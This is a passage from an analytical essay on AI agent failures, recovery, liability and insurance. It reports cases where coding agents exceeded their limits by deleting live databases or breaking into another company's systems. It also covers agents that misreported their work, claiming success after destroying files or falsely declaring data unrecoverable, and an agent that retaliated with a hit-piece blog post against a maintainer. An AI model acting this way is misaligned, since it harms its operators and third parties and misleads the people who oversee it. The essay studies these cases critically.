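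Some physical actions can also wait, though a humanoid can't pause while it is falling. A robot holding a kettle can ask for approval before it pours, as long as it can hold the kettle safely in the meantime.

Some software also acts too fast for a person to intervene. An agent that traded as fast as Knight Capital's faulty system would need an automatic limit on its orders, just as the arm needs an automatic stop.

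## Whether recovery worked when agents did damage

Limits and approvals don't catch every harmful action, so the harm from a software agent's mistake often depends on what people can repair afterwards. Agents have deleted several real databases, and the owners and hosting companies have described what the agent damaged, how soon somebody noticed, what people restored and how, what stayed lost, and who was harmed outside the operator's business.

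### Two losses in July 2025

In July 2025, Jason Lemkin, who runs SaaStr, a community for founders of software companies, was building an application with a coding agent from Replit. The agent deleted his live database during a freeze, when it was supposed to change nothing. The database held data on more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies, according to Fortune (2025).

Lemkin seems to have noticed the deletion when he started his next session. The agent told him that it had destroyed every version of the database and that Replit's rollback function didn't cover databases. He tried the rollback anyway and it worked, according to his post quoted in The Register's *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user’s production database* (2025). The Stack points out that Replit's documentation already said a rollback includes database changes. A Replit spokesperson told IT Brew that the agent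 had "hallucinated" and that the company now makes it search the documentation for accurate information.

According to the same documentation, a rollback discards all changes made after the checkpoint, including the user's own edits. Neither Fortune nor The Register reports any permanent loss, or any harm to the people and companies in the database.

Even a successful rollback needs checking. The Register reports that Replit's agent had also created a database of 4,000 fictional people, so an owner who only counts the records after a restore could mistake invented ones for real ones.

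Replit's chief executive announced that the company would separate development databases from live ones automatically, improve its rollback system and add a mode in which the agent can only plan. Separating the databases is the most useful of these changes for preventing a repeat, because an agent that can reach only a development copy can't delete live data.

A few days after Lemkin's loss, a product manager named Anuraag Gupta lost files for good while trying out Gemini CLI, Google's coding agent for the command line. He had asked it to move the contents of a folder into a new subfolder. Vanlightly, in *Remediation*, retraces the steps:

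1. The agent tried to create the subfolder. The command failed, but the agent continued as if it had worked.
2. It moved the files one by one to the subfolder that didn't exist.
3. It listed the original folder, found it empty and reported that this stage of the work was complete.

The moves overwrote all but one of the files, according to AI Incident Database's *Google Gemini CLI Reportedly Deletes User Files After Misinterpreting Command Sequence*. To detect this in the third step, the agent needed to check the new folder, because the original folder would be empty whether or not the files had arrived safely.

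Gupta saw that the files were gone and asked the agent to undo the operation, but it looked for them in a place that had never existed. Vanlightly concludes that agents may be unfit to repair their own damage, because the false belief that caused a mistake also misleads the agent during the repair. He recommends preparing recovery in advance and keeping it outside the agent. A record of every command would have shown Gupta what had happened, but restoring the contents would have required a saved copy of each file. Lemkin had saved copies because Replit had been making checkpoints.

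### Backups that disappeared with the database

Alexey Grigorev runs the course platform of DataTalks.Club, which teaches data engineering. On February 26, 2026, he was using Claude Code to set up another website when he lost a live database and its visible backups. Fortune (2026) traces the deletion to a small setup mistake on a new laptop.

Grigorev explains the mistake in *How I Dropped Our Production Database*. He used Terraform, a program that builds and removes cloud servers and databases. Terraform keeps a list of everything it manages in a file, which he had left on his old computer. Without the list, Terraform treated the live system as missing and started to build a second one. Grigorev stopped it and told the agent to delete only the duplicates. Meanwhile, he copied the old files to his new laptop. The agent replaced the new list with the old one, then ran the Terraform command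 that removes everything on the list, which now included the live course platform.

The command ran at about 11 p.m., and Grigorev soon found that the platform was down. The database held two and a half years of homework, projects and scores, and one table had 1,943,200 rows. The daily backups had disappeared from his account along with the database.

Around midnight, Grigorev upgraded to faster support from Amazon Web Services (AWS), which hosted the database, adding about 10% to his bill. Support staff found a copy of the database that he couldn't see, and AWS restored it 24 hours after the deletion. If that copy was the previous night's 2 a.m. backup, it was missing up to 21 hours of new work. However, Grigorev mentions no such gap and writes that all the homework assignments were visible. Students were without the platform for about a day.

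The agent had suggested keeping the new website's infrastructure separate from the course platform's, but Grigorev combined them to save perhaps $5 to $10 a month. While he waited for AWS, he was planning how to rebuild the current course's records. He wrote that the loss would have been permanent for older courses.

PocketOS, a company that makes software for car rental businesses, had a similar loss on April 24, 2026. Its coding agent, Cursor running Claude Opus 4.6, was working in a test environment when it ran into a problem with login details and tried to fix it by deleting a storage disk, which turned out to hold the live database. Crane writes in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data* that the deletion took nine seconds and also erased the backups on the same disk. The newest backup he could find was three months old.

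Jeremy Crane, the company's founder, alerted the head of Railway, the hosting company, within ten minutes. More than 30 hours later, Railway still couldn't tell him whether it could recover the data. That weekend, drivers arrived at rental offices that had no record of their bookings, and Crane spent Saturday helping the offices reconstruct reservations from payment records, calendars and emails. The restored database was missing some newer customers, but the payment system kept billing them.

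Railway recovered the data on Sunday. Crane and Railway's chief executive both said it took about 30 minutes once they were in contact, according to *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database* (Leib, 2026). Tom's Hardware describes the data as restored "apparently in full". *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that* (Abdelwahab) explains that Railway had kept offsite copies for disasters such as a fire or a hardware failure. The deletion had made the backups look unavailable on the customer's screen.

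PocketOS got its records back, but the rental offices had still lost working time on Saturday. If, for illustration, 100 offices each needed eight extra hours of work at $25 an hour, they would lose $20,000 in total, even with every record restored. The delay also complicated the repair, because any booking that an office entered in the three-month-old copy over the weekend was missing from the recovered database, and someone had to combine the two.

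Crane and Railway disagree about whether the agent's access key could have been more limited. Crane, who had created it to manage web addresses, wrote that Railway offered no way to limit what such a key could do. Abdelwahab, who works for Railway, replied that keys with narrower permissions existed but conceded that the website didn't make the right choice obvious.

They agree that the deletion took effect immediately. Customers who deleted a disk through Railway's website had 48 hours to undo it, but the programming interface that the agent used had no such delay. Railway has since added the delay there too, so the same request from the agent could now be undone. This is an example of Zhai and colleagues' point that the available actions determine how much damage a mistake does.

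Eleven days before the PocketOS deletion, a Railway employee told another customer that a deletion through the programming interface was immediate and permanent. The customer had asked in the support thread *Postgress volume lost* whether any copy remained of a disk deleted on April 13. The thread doesn't show whether an agent had requested the deletion, or whether Railway had an offsite copy it could have used. Crane's post drew more than 6.8 million views, so public attention may have helped him reach someone who could arrange a recovery, but customers can't count on getting that attention.

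### A post that nobody could take back

In February 2026, an agent harmed someone who had never agreed to use it. Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer maintainer of the charting library matplotlib, rejected a code contribution from an agent called MJ Rathbun because the project requires a person to be involved in each contribution. The agent replied with a link to a blog post accusing him of prejudice, according to Willison (2026).

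The attack was detected almost immediately because the agent itself supplied the link. But restoring a backup of the blog or the agent would not have helped, because readers had already seen the accusations. In *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, Shambaugh estimates that about a quarter of the comments he saw took the agent's side, generally where people had followed a direct link to its blog. This is one person's impression, but it suggests that his reply didn't reach everyone who read the attack.

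The news site Ars Technica then published an article containing quotations that Shambaugh had never written. His website blocks AI tools, so he suspected that one had invented the quotations. Ars Technica took the article down and acknowledged that AI had fabricated them, but an archived copy remained online.

The agent's operator later came forward anonymously and described the project as a social experiment, according to a post by Shambaugh that Longterm Wiki reproduces. The operator didn't explain why the agent kept running for six days after the attack. Switching it off wouldn't have changed what people had already read, but it would have stopped the agent from posting again. Shambaugh couldn't tell at first whether a person had told the agent to attack him. The answer made little difference to his reputation, but it matters for deciding who is responsible for the harm.

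Agents that break into someone else's computers also cause damage that their operator can't repair alone. In the attack on Hugging Face mentioned earlier, OpenAI could stop its own agents but had no right to restore or search Hugging Face's servers. The victim of any such break-in has to work out for itself what the intruder changed or read.

### What separated recovery from loss

| Case | What the agent damaged | When someone noticed | What people restored | What stayed lost | Who else suffered |
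|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replit | Live database | Apparently the next session | The data, from a Replit checkpoint | No reported data | Nobody, according to the published accounts |
| Gemini CLI | A user's files | The same session | Nothing | All but one file | Nobody known |
| DataTalks.Club | Servers, database and visible backups | Within about an hour | The data, from a copy held by AWS | About a day of service | Students |
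| PocketOS | Database and recent backups | Within ten minutes | The data, from Railway's offsite copy | Two days of normal business | Car rental firms and their customers |
| MJ Rathbun | Shambaugh's reputation | Almost at once | Nothing | Control over what readers believed | Shambaugh |

All three databases were restored from copies that the agent hadn't destroyed. In the two 2026 cases, the owners didn't know those copies existed, and their own recent backups had been lost with the originals, so recovery was partly luck. Robot owners mostly can't be lucky in this way, because suppliers don't keep copies of physical objects such as a customer's heirloom plate.

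Grigorev has since made his recovery less dependent on luck. He keeps backups that Terraform doesn't control and has switched on two settings that block deletion. Every night, a program builds a new database from the latest backup and runs a simple query to check that it works, which leaves him with a spare at most about a day old. The test would catch a backup that won't open, but not one with a wrong number in it. He no longer lets the agent run Terraform commands, so he has given up some of the convenience that made it attractive.

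Personal computers often have no backup. Docker describes a coding agent that wiped a developer's Mac. By the time someone tried to recover the data, the drive had overwritten the freed space with zeros. Docker sells software for isolating programs, so it has a commercial interest in such stories.

Quick detection helped, but it couldn't make up for a missing copy. Gupta noticed his loss as quickly as anyone, yet recovered nothing. Under Railway's new 48-hour rule, staff who are away for the weekend could still discover a Friday evening deletion too late to cancel it, and would again depend on the offsite copy.

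The damage in these cases was easier to detect than most, because a missing database takes a website down. If an agent changes one price, every backup may contain the wrong price by the time someone notices.

The agents' own reports both understated and overstated the damage. Gemini CLI reported success after destroying files, and Replit's agent reported a permanent loss that wasn't permanent. In May 2026, the user danniel-porto complained in *The railway agent WIPED my production database volume!* that Railway's built-in agent had erased a database. According to Railway's automated reply, the screenshots showed the changes as "Discarded", so the system had never applied them. Railway's agent prepares destructive changes for the user to review, and this step seems to have prevented the damage even though the agent reported otherwise.

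A false report of permanent loss can cause a loss. If Lemkin had believed the agent, he might have abandoned data that a rollback could restore. He told Fortune that, knowing what he knows now, he would have challenged the agent's claim. After a suspected deletion, it is safer to stop the agent, leave the remaining files and disks alone, and ask the hosting company what copies it has.

### How far the cases can be trusted

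Case reports are a poor guide to how often recovery succeeds, because an engineer who restores a file in two minutes has little reason to write about it. Suppose agents make 1,000 destructive mistakes, and people fully repair 900 of them. If 1% of the repaired mistakes and 30% of the other 100 become public, there will be public reports of 9 recoveries and 30 permanent losses. A reader would conclude that about 77% of the mistakes caused permanent loss, when the true figure was 10%.

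Incident records can also be biased towards successful recoveries, because a dramatic failure that ends well attracts more attention than a loss with little drama. The AI Incident Database lists five reports about Replit, where the data was recovered, and only one about Gemini CLI, where it wasn't. The OECD's incident monitor gathers cases automatically from news sources, so it will miss failures that no journalist covers.

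*Volume Removal By Integrated AI Agent*, a support thread on Railway's website, may describe one such failure. The customer who started it, johanstivenrengifo, had asked the built-in agent to look into a connection error, and wrote that it deleted a disk with about 400 megabytes of backups of a live database. Nobody replied. The customer later marked the thread as solved without recording whether the data had come back.

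As with the robot injury records, even a complete list of losses wouldn't give a rate without a measure of exposure, which for agents is how much work they did. Anthropic's estimate of the share of actions that are irreversible doesn't provide that rate either, because it doesn't separate mistakes from intended actions.

Agents' published explanations for deleting something are also weak evidence. Lemkin and Crane both asked their agents for an explanation and published the answers, which read like confessions. A language model can write a plausible account of its mistake even if the account doesn't describe what caused it. The hosting company's request log is better evidence of what the agent did, but it doesn't show why.

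Companies also have reasons to describe a failure favourably. Crane wrote his angriest post before he knew that the data was safe, and Railway published its account while promoting new protections. Their accounts are more convincing where they agree, as on the missing waiting period and the eventual recovery. The evidence for the Gemini CLI case comes from Gupta's report and the log he published.

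Engineers deleted live databases by mistake long before they used agents. Finding out whether agents make such losses more common would require comparing people and agents doing similar work with the same access and backups, but a collection of agent failures covers only the agents.

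## Whether liability and insurance set the bar

On one view, robots have to be so reliable mainly because their makers face larger lawsuits than makers of software agents do. After Railway restored PocketOS's database, the car rental offices still bore the cost of a Saturday's extra work. If a robot had broken a customer's hip in one of those offices, the customer would have had a much better chance of winning compensation. If this view is right, a change in the law would change how reliable each machine needs to be, even if the machines did as much harm as before.

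### Why lost money is harder to claim

A pedestrian hit by a car can sue its operator even if they have no contract. The claim can include lost wages because they result from the injury. Many legal systems restrict claims between strangers for pure economic loss, which is financial loss that doesn't result from injury or property damage.

In the English case *Spartan Steel v Martin* (1972), a contractor's workers cut the cable supplying a steel factory with electricity, and the power cut spoiled the metal in the furnace. The factory recovered the value of that metal and the profit it would have made on it. It couldn't recover the profit it lost on four more melts while the power was off, because that loss didn't follow from the spoiled metal.

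Courts restrict such claims partly because one mistake can cost a huge number of people money. The American judge Benjamin Cardozo warned in 1931 of "liability in an indeterminate amount, for an indeterminate time, to an indeterminate class". This worry applies well to software, since a failure at one hosting company can stop work at thousands of businesses for a day. Critics reply that courts already allow so many exceptions that this fear can't justify the rule.

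| Country | Money lost through a stranger's carelessness |
|---|---|
| England | Usually no claim, with exceptions such as careless statements that someone relied on |
| Germany | The general rule on damages doesn't cover it, so courts often turn to contract law |
| France | The victim can claim if the loss is certain and direct, as with other losses |
| Sweden | Normally no claim unless someone committed a crime |
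| United States | Most states restrict claims, but California, New Jersey and Alaska have allowed some |

A customer can also sue under a contract, but software contracts often exclude lost profits and cap the seller's liability, for example at one year's fees. Under that cap, a company that pays $1,000 a year for a payment agent and loses $10,000 through the agent's mistake could recover at most $1,000.

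### The maker's share of the loss

The break-even model can include this by adding m, the share of an unrecovered loss that the maker has to pay. The maker's expected cost of a failure is then

K = rc + (1 − r)mL

For the payment agent, each payment is worth $5, 90% of failures are recoverable at $20 each, and the remaining failures cost $10,000.

| Maker's share of the loss | Maker's cost per failure | Highest tolerable failure rate |
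|---|---|---|
| All of it | $1,018 | about 0.5% |
| A tenth | $118 | about 4.1% |
| None | $18 | about 22% |

A maker that bears only a tenth of the loss has much less reason to prevent it, although the harm is the same. Halving a failure rate of 0.4% saves the maker about $2 per payment if it bears the whole loss and about 24 cents if it bears a tenth.

The customer bears the other $9,000. At a failure rate of 4.1%, with one failure in ten unrecovered, that loss averages about $37 per payment. A customer who knew the failure rate would refuse to use the agent for routine bills. A cap on liability therefore protects an unreliable agent only if customers don't know the risk or if the loss falls on outsiders. Outsiders such as pedestrians can't protect themselves by choosing which company's car drives past them.

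### What the EU directive covers

The European Union's *Directive of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024), Directive 2024/2853, replaces rules from 1985 and makes it easier to claim compensation for some software failures. The injured person must prove that the product was defective, that they suffered damage and that the defect caused it, but not that the maker was careless.

Under the directive, software counts as a product even if customers use it over the internet, and a company that develops an AI system counts as a manufacturer. The directive excludes free and open-source software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity. As long as a manufacturer can still update its product, it remains responsible for defects its updates introduce and for failing to supply necessary safety updates.

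Proving a defect in a large neural network may be very hard. If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, and the claimant shows that a defect is likely, the court must presume that the product was defective. It can presume in the same way that the defect caused the damage. The maker can then try to prove otherwise.

Only individuals can claim, and only for three kinds of damage: death or injury, including medically recognised psychological harm; damage to property, except the defective product itself and anything used only for work; and the destruction or corruption of data not used for work. Any work use rules out a claim for data, so if a defective program ruins a laptop that its owner uses both privately and for work, the owner can claim for the laptop but not for files used for both.

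| Failure caused by a defect | Claim under the directive |
|---|---|
| A robot breaks a visitor's hip | Yes |
| A robot breaks its owner's heirloom plate | Yes, for the plate |
| An agent deletes someone's only copy of their family photos | Yes, for the resulting material loss |
| An agent deletes the photos, but a free backup exists | Normally nothing to claim |
| An agent deletes a company's database | No |
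| An agent pays $10,000 to the wrong account | No, because this is pure economic loss |
| An agent reveals a patient's diagnosis | Not for the breach of privacy alone |

People can still claim under other laws, such as data protection law for the leaked diagnosis. The directive also removes a €500 threshold for property claims, according to Legal 500's *Your Software Is About To Become A “Product”* (2026), so even a claim for a cheap plate can qualify. Neither a contract nor national law can cap what a maker owes the injured person.

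For a claim that the directive covers, m can therefore be close to one, as long as the victim can prove the case and the maker can pay. The directive doesn't change m for a company's lost data or a mistaken payment. It makes the law treat software more like robots, but mainly for the kinds of harm that robots already cause.

The new rules apply to products that makers place on the market after December 9, 2026, which was also the deadline for national laws. An individual generally can't enforce a directive against a private company until national law puts it into effect, and many countries were late. About two months before the deadline, only Hungary and Croatia had finished, 12 other countries had started, and 13, including France and Spain, had reported no significant progress (Eversheds Sutherland, *Same Rules; Different Routes*, 2026). Germany published its act on October 27 (A&O Shearman,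 *New Product Liability Act Promulgated*, 2026). Austria's government still hadn't sent a bill to parliament on December 4 (Januschewsky, *Neue Produkthaftung*, 2026).

EU lawmakers disagree about whether to revive separate liability rules for AI. Stanciuc (2026), in *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules*, quotes a Green member of the European Parliament: "If a phone charger explodes in your house, we never call it innovative". The comparison works for a robot that starts a fire, but product liability has never covered financial losses well, including those a software agent might cause.

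Britain may follow the EU in treating software as a product. Legal 500 reports that the Law Commission, which advises on reforming the law of England and Wales, opened a consultation on this in October 2026 and expects to publish its final report in late 2027.

### Two collisions

On October 2, 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and knocked her into the path of a driverless car run by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The Cruise car hit her and stopped. It then tried to pull over, a manoeuvre meant to bring it to a safe state, and dragged her about 6 metres.

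| Date | Consequence for Cruise |
|---|---|
| October 2023 | California suspends its driverless permits, and Cruise halts driverless service nationwide |
| 2024 | It settles with the pedestrian, reportedly for $8 million to $12 million |
| June 2024 | It agrees to pay California's utilities regulator $112,500 |
| September 2024 | It agrees to pay the federal road safety regulator $1.5 million |
| November 2024 | It agrees to a $500,000 criminal fine |
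| December 2024 | General Motors stops funding the robotaxi business |

The three penalties came to about $2.1 million, and they punished Cruise for incomplete or false reports about the dragging, not for the collision. General Motors, which had spent more than $10 billion on Cruise, attributed the closure to the time and money needed to expand and to growing competition, so the collision may not have been the decisive reason. But losing the permits stopped Cruise's driverless cars from earning anything, which probably hurt the company far more than the fines and the settlement.

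Tesla has lost a much larger sum in court, at least for now. In April 2019, George McGee was driving a Model S in Florida using Autopilot, Tesla's driver assistance system. He bent down to look for his phone, and the car ran a red light and a stop sign at about 62 miles an hour. It hit a parked car, killing Naibel Benavides Leon and seriously injuring her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo. In August 2025, a federal jury in Miami found Tesla 33% responsible, according to the Chinese news report *Model S自动驾驶致路人死亡 特斯拉被判赔2.4亿美元！三州总检察长要求撤销判决* (快科技, 2026). The jury ordered Tesla to pay about $43 million in compensation and $200 million in punitive damages.

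The jury assigned Tesla a third of the responsibility, which came to $43 million, so it valued the whole harm at about $130 million. The $243 million award is almost 1.9 times that. If the same multiple applied to every unrecovered failure of the self-driving car in the break-even model, the car's tolerable failure rate would fall from about 0.1% to about 0.05%. The average multiple, m, is surely lower, since many victims settle for less or never sue. If one victim in five won such an award and the others got nothing, m would be about 0.37.

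The case was still on appeal in November 2026. Tesla argues that the driver's recklessness, not a defect, caused the crash (Curley, 2026, *Tesla Asks 11th Circ. To Vacate $243M Fatal Crash Verdict*). The victims' side answers that defects contributed to the crash and that Tesla misled the driver about Autopilot's safety (Curley, 2026, *Family Tells 11th Circ. Tesla Can't Undo $243M Crash Verdict*).

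Business groups led by the US Chamber of Commerce told the court that the $243 million verdict against Tesla could stifle innovation (Kang (2026), *Tesla's $243M Crash Verdict Can't Stand, Biz Groups Say*). An association of lawyers who represent injured people replied that large awards encourage safer products (Curley (2026), *Plaintiffs Bar Says $243M Tesla Verdict Doesn't Hurt Innovation*).

In the model, a maker that expects to pay more than the harm it causes may hold back a car whose benefits exceed its harms, while one that expects to pay less may release a car whose harms exceed its benefits. Three state attorneys general want the court to throw out the verdict against Tesla, or at least limit the punitive damages to three times the compensation. With that limit, Tesla would owe about $172 million, which is still about 1.3 times the whole harm.

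### Claims over software mistakes

The best-known ruling on a chatbot's mistake, *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, involved far less money. Air Canada's chatbot told Jake Moffatt, whose grandmother had died, that he could buy a ticket and apply for the reduced bereavement fare afterwards. The airline's policy didn't allow this. In February 2024, a tribunal in British Columbia rejected the airline's argument that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions and ordered it to pay about 812 Canadian dollars, including interest and fees. Air Canada said it would comply.

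Moffatt suffered no injury or property damage, so his successful claim was for pure economic loss. He won because he was a customer who had reasonably relied on a careless statement, which is one of the recognised exceptions. The chatbot only answered questions, so the ruling doesn't settle who pays when an agent sends someone's money to the wrong place.

English law may lead to similar results. In July 2026, the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, a group that explains how existing law applies to new technology, published a statement on harm from AI. *AI liability clarified?* reports the taskforce's view that a business can't escape responsibility for false information just because a chatbot produced it, but that developers of general-purpose models won't usually be liable for downstream harm they couldn't foresee. The statement isn't law, although English judges have adopted earlier ones.

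Lawsuits over agents' actions have begun, but the main ones don't seek compensation for a victim's losses. California's attorney general sued OpenAI on November 16, 2026, over the attack on Hugging Face and other incidents. The state wants an injunction and $2,500 for each proven violation, according to EconoTimes' *California Seeks Injunction Over Alleged OpenAI Agent Breaches* (2026). The penalty would be $1.75 million if the court counted each of the roughly 700 agents as one violation. PYMNTS's *OpenAI’s Agents Broke Out, and California Sent the Bill* (2026) points out that when an AI company's test agents break into another company's systems, the victim pays for the clean-up.

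Four nonprofit organisations have also sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX. Their *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (Irreplaceable Education Fund, 2026) asks for a court order, not damages. The claims in both lawsuits are allegations so far. Anthropic has warned that liability for autonomous AI is an open legal question, as Kovacs (2026) reports in *Anthropic Flags AI Agent Liability Risks as OpenAI Faces Hacking Lawsuit*.

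### Who pays for an agent's bad payment

US banks and shops have started to assign the losses from agents' payments without waiting for the courts. Citi's online agreement now makes customers responsible for what agents do with their accounts if the customers gave them access, according to Black Enterprise's *Major Banks Warn Customers Could Be Liable For AI Mistakes* (2026). Target treats a purchase by a customer's agent as one the customer authorised. JPMorgan Chase warned of a possible "transfer of liability" to customers who use outside agents, according to The Paypers' *JPMorgan Chase blocks outside AI agents from accounts* (2026).

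These terms don't override consumer law. US rules protect customers against unauthorised electronic transfers, but a transfer usually doesn't count as unauthorised if the customer gave the login to the person who made it. It is unclear whether an AI agent counts as such a person. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) points out that the EU directive doesn't cover such losses either.

Meta has voluntarily accepted part of the risk. Its agent, Muse, comes with free cover of up to $1,000 per claim for losses and some other problems, according to Cybernews' *JPMorgan blocks outside AI agents from customer accounts*. If the cover applied to a $10,000 payment to the wrong account, Meta would bear a tenth of the loss, as in the second row of the payment agent's table.

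### What insurers' decisions show

Insurers have a financial reason to judge these risks accurately, since they lose money if they charge too little and lose customers if they charge too much. They already have useful data on self-driving cars. The reinsurer Swiss Re worked with Waymo on a 2024 study that compared liability claims over 25.3 million driverless miles with claims against human drivers in the same areas.

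| Type of claim | Waymo | Expected for human drivers | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Property damage | 9 | 78 | 88% lower |
| Injury | 2 | 26 | 92% lower |

Two injury claims is a small number to judge from, but even allowing for chance, the true average for that distance is unlikely to be above seven. Waymo's own researchers took part in the study, and a claim only means that somebody asked for money. Still, the results suggest that a robot can do dangerous work and cost less to insure than the person it replaces. The premium depends on how often accidents happen as well as how severe the worst one could be.

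Insurers are more cautious about AI errors in general. Since January 2026, US insurers have been able to use standard clauses from Verisk, a company that drafts policy wording, to exclude harm involving generative AI from general liability policies. The insurer W. R. Berkley has drafted a broader exclusion for policies covering professional mistakes and company directors' decisions. Other firms insure against AI errors. Munich Re has insured the performance of AI systems since 2018, and the start-up Armilla began offering policies through Lloyd's of London in 2025.

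An insurer may exclude AI because it lacks data or fears that many customers will claim at once, even if it doesn't expect AI to cause more harm than people do. Suppose it sells 10,000 policies, each with a one-in-1,000 chance a year of a $1 million claim. If the failures are independent, the insurer can expect about ten claims a year and will rarely see more than 20. If all the customers use the same model and one fault would affect them all, the average is still ten claims a year, but the insurer would pay nothing in most years and $10 billion in the year of the fault.

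An insurer can limit how many robots it covers from one fleet, but it may not know which of its customers use software agents that depend on the same model.

Insurance also changes who pays for a failure. A maker that pays a fixed premium saves nothing by preventing one more accident, unless the insurer lowers the premium for safer products. In Italy, a decree in force since September 30, 2026, lets people harmed by an AI system sue the liability insurer directly, according to Mondaq's *Italy's Evolving AI Framework*.

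### Whether liability adds to the harm

If a maker had to pay exactly for the harm it caused, m would be one, and the law would add nothing to the reliability that the harm already justifies. Liability is a separate cause only when the maker expects to pay more or less than that. The Tesla verdict, if it survives, would be an example of paying more. Makers often pay less for mistaken payments and lost business data. The law therefore probably widens the gap between robots and software agents, but it didn't create the gap, because a car that hits a pedestrian would do severe harm even in a country with no courts.

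Regulators can also set the bar before anyone wins a lawsuit. California banned Waymo from freeways, and it suspended Cruise's permits within about three weeks of the collision. Software agents rarely need a permit that an authority can suspend, so this kind of decision is less of a threat to their makers.

Companies also restrict agents voluntarily. JPMorgan, Citi and Charles Schwab block outside agents from making transactions in customers' accounts, but outside tools can still read some account data through approved connections. Bank of America's chief executive wants a person to stay involved when money leaves an account, according to IBTimes UK's *Unauthorized AI Agents Are Already Inside Bank Accounts*. The banks may be protecting their business as well as their customers, since agents could move deposits to competitors that pay more interest.

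OpenAI and Anthropic also paused some of their work in 2026 after incidents involving their agents, before any court had ruled on such an incident. Fear of future lawsuits may have played a part, but protecting its reputation and preventing further damage are reasons enough for a company to pause, especially if it wants other businesses to trust its agents with their systems.

The EU directive will make a partial test possible. A company that sells the same coding agent to individuals and businesses will be liable without fault if a defect destroys an individual's private files, but not if it destroys a business's database. If liability sets the bar, the version for individuals should get stronger protection against deletion. If businesses get equally strong protection, the fear of losing customers probably matters more than the directive.
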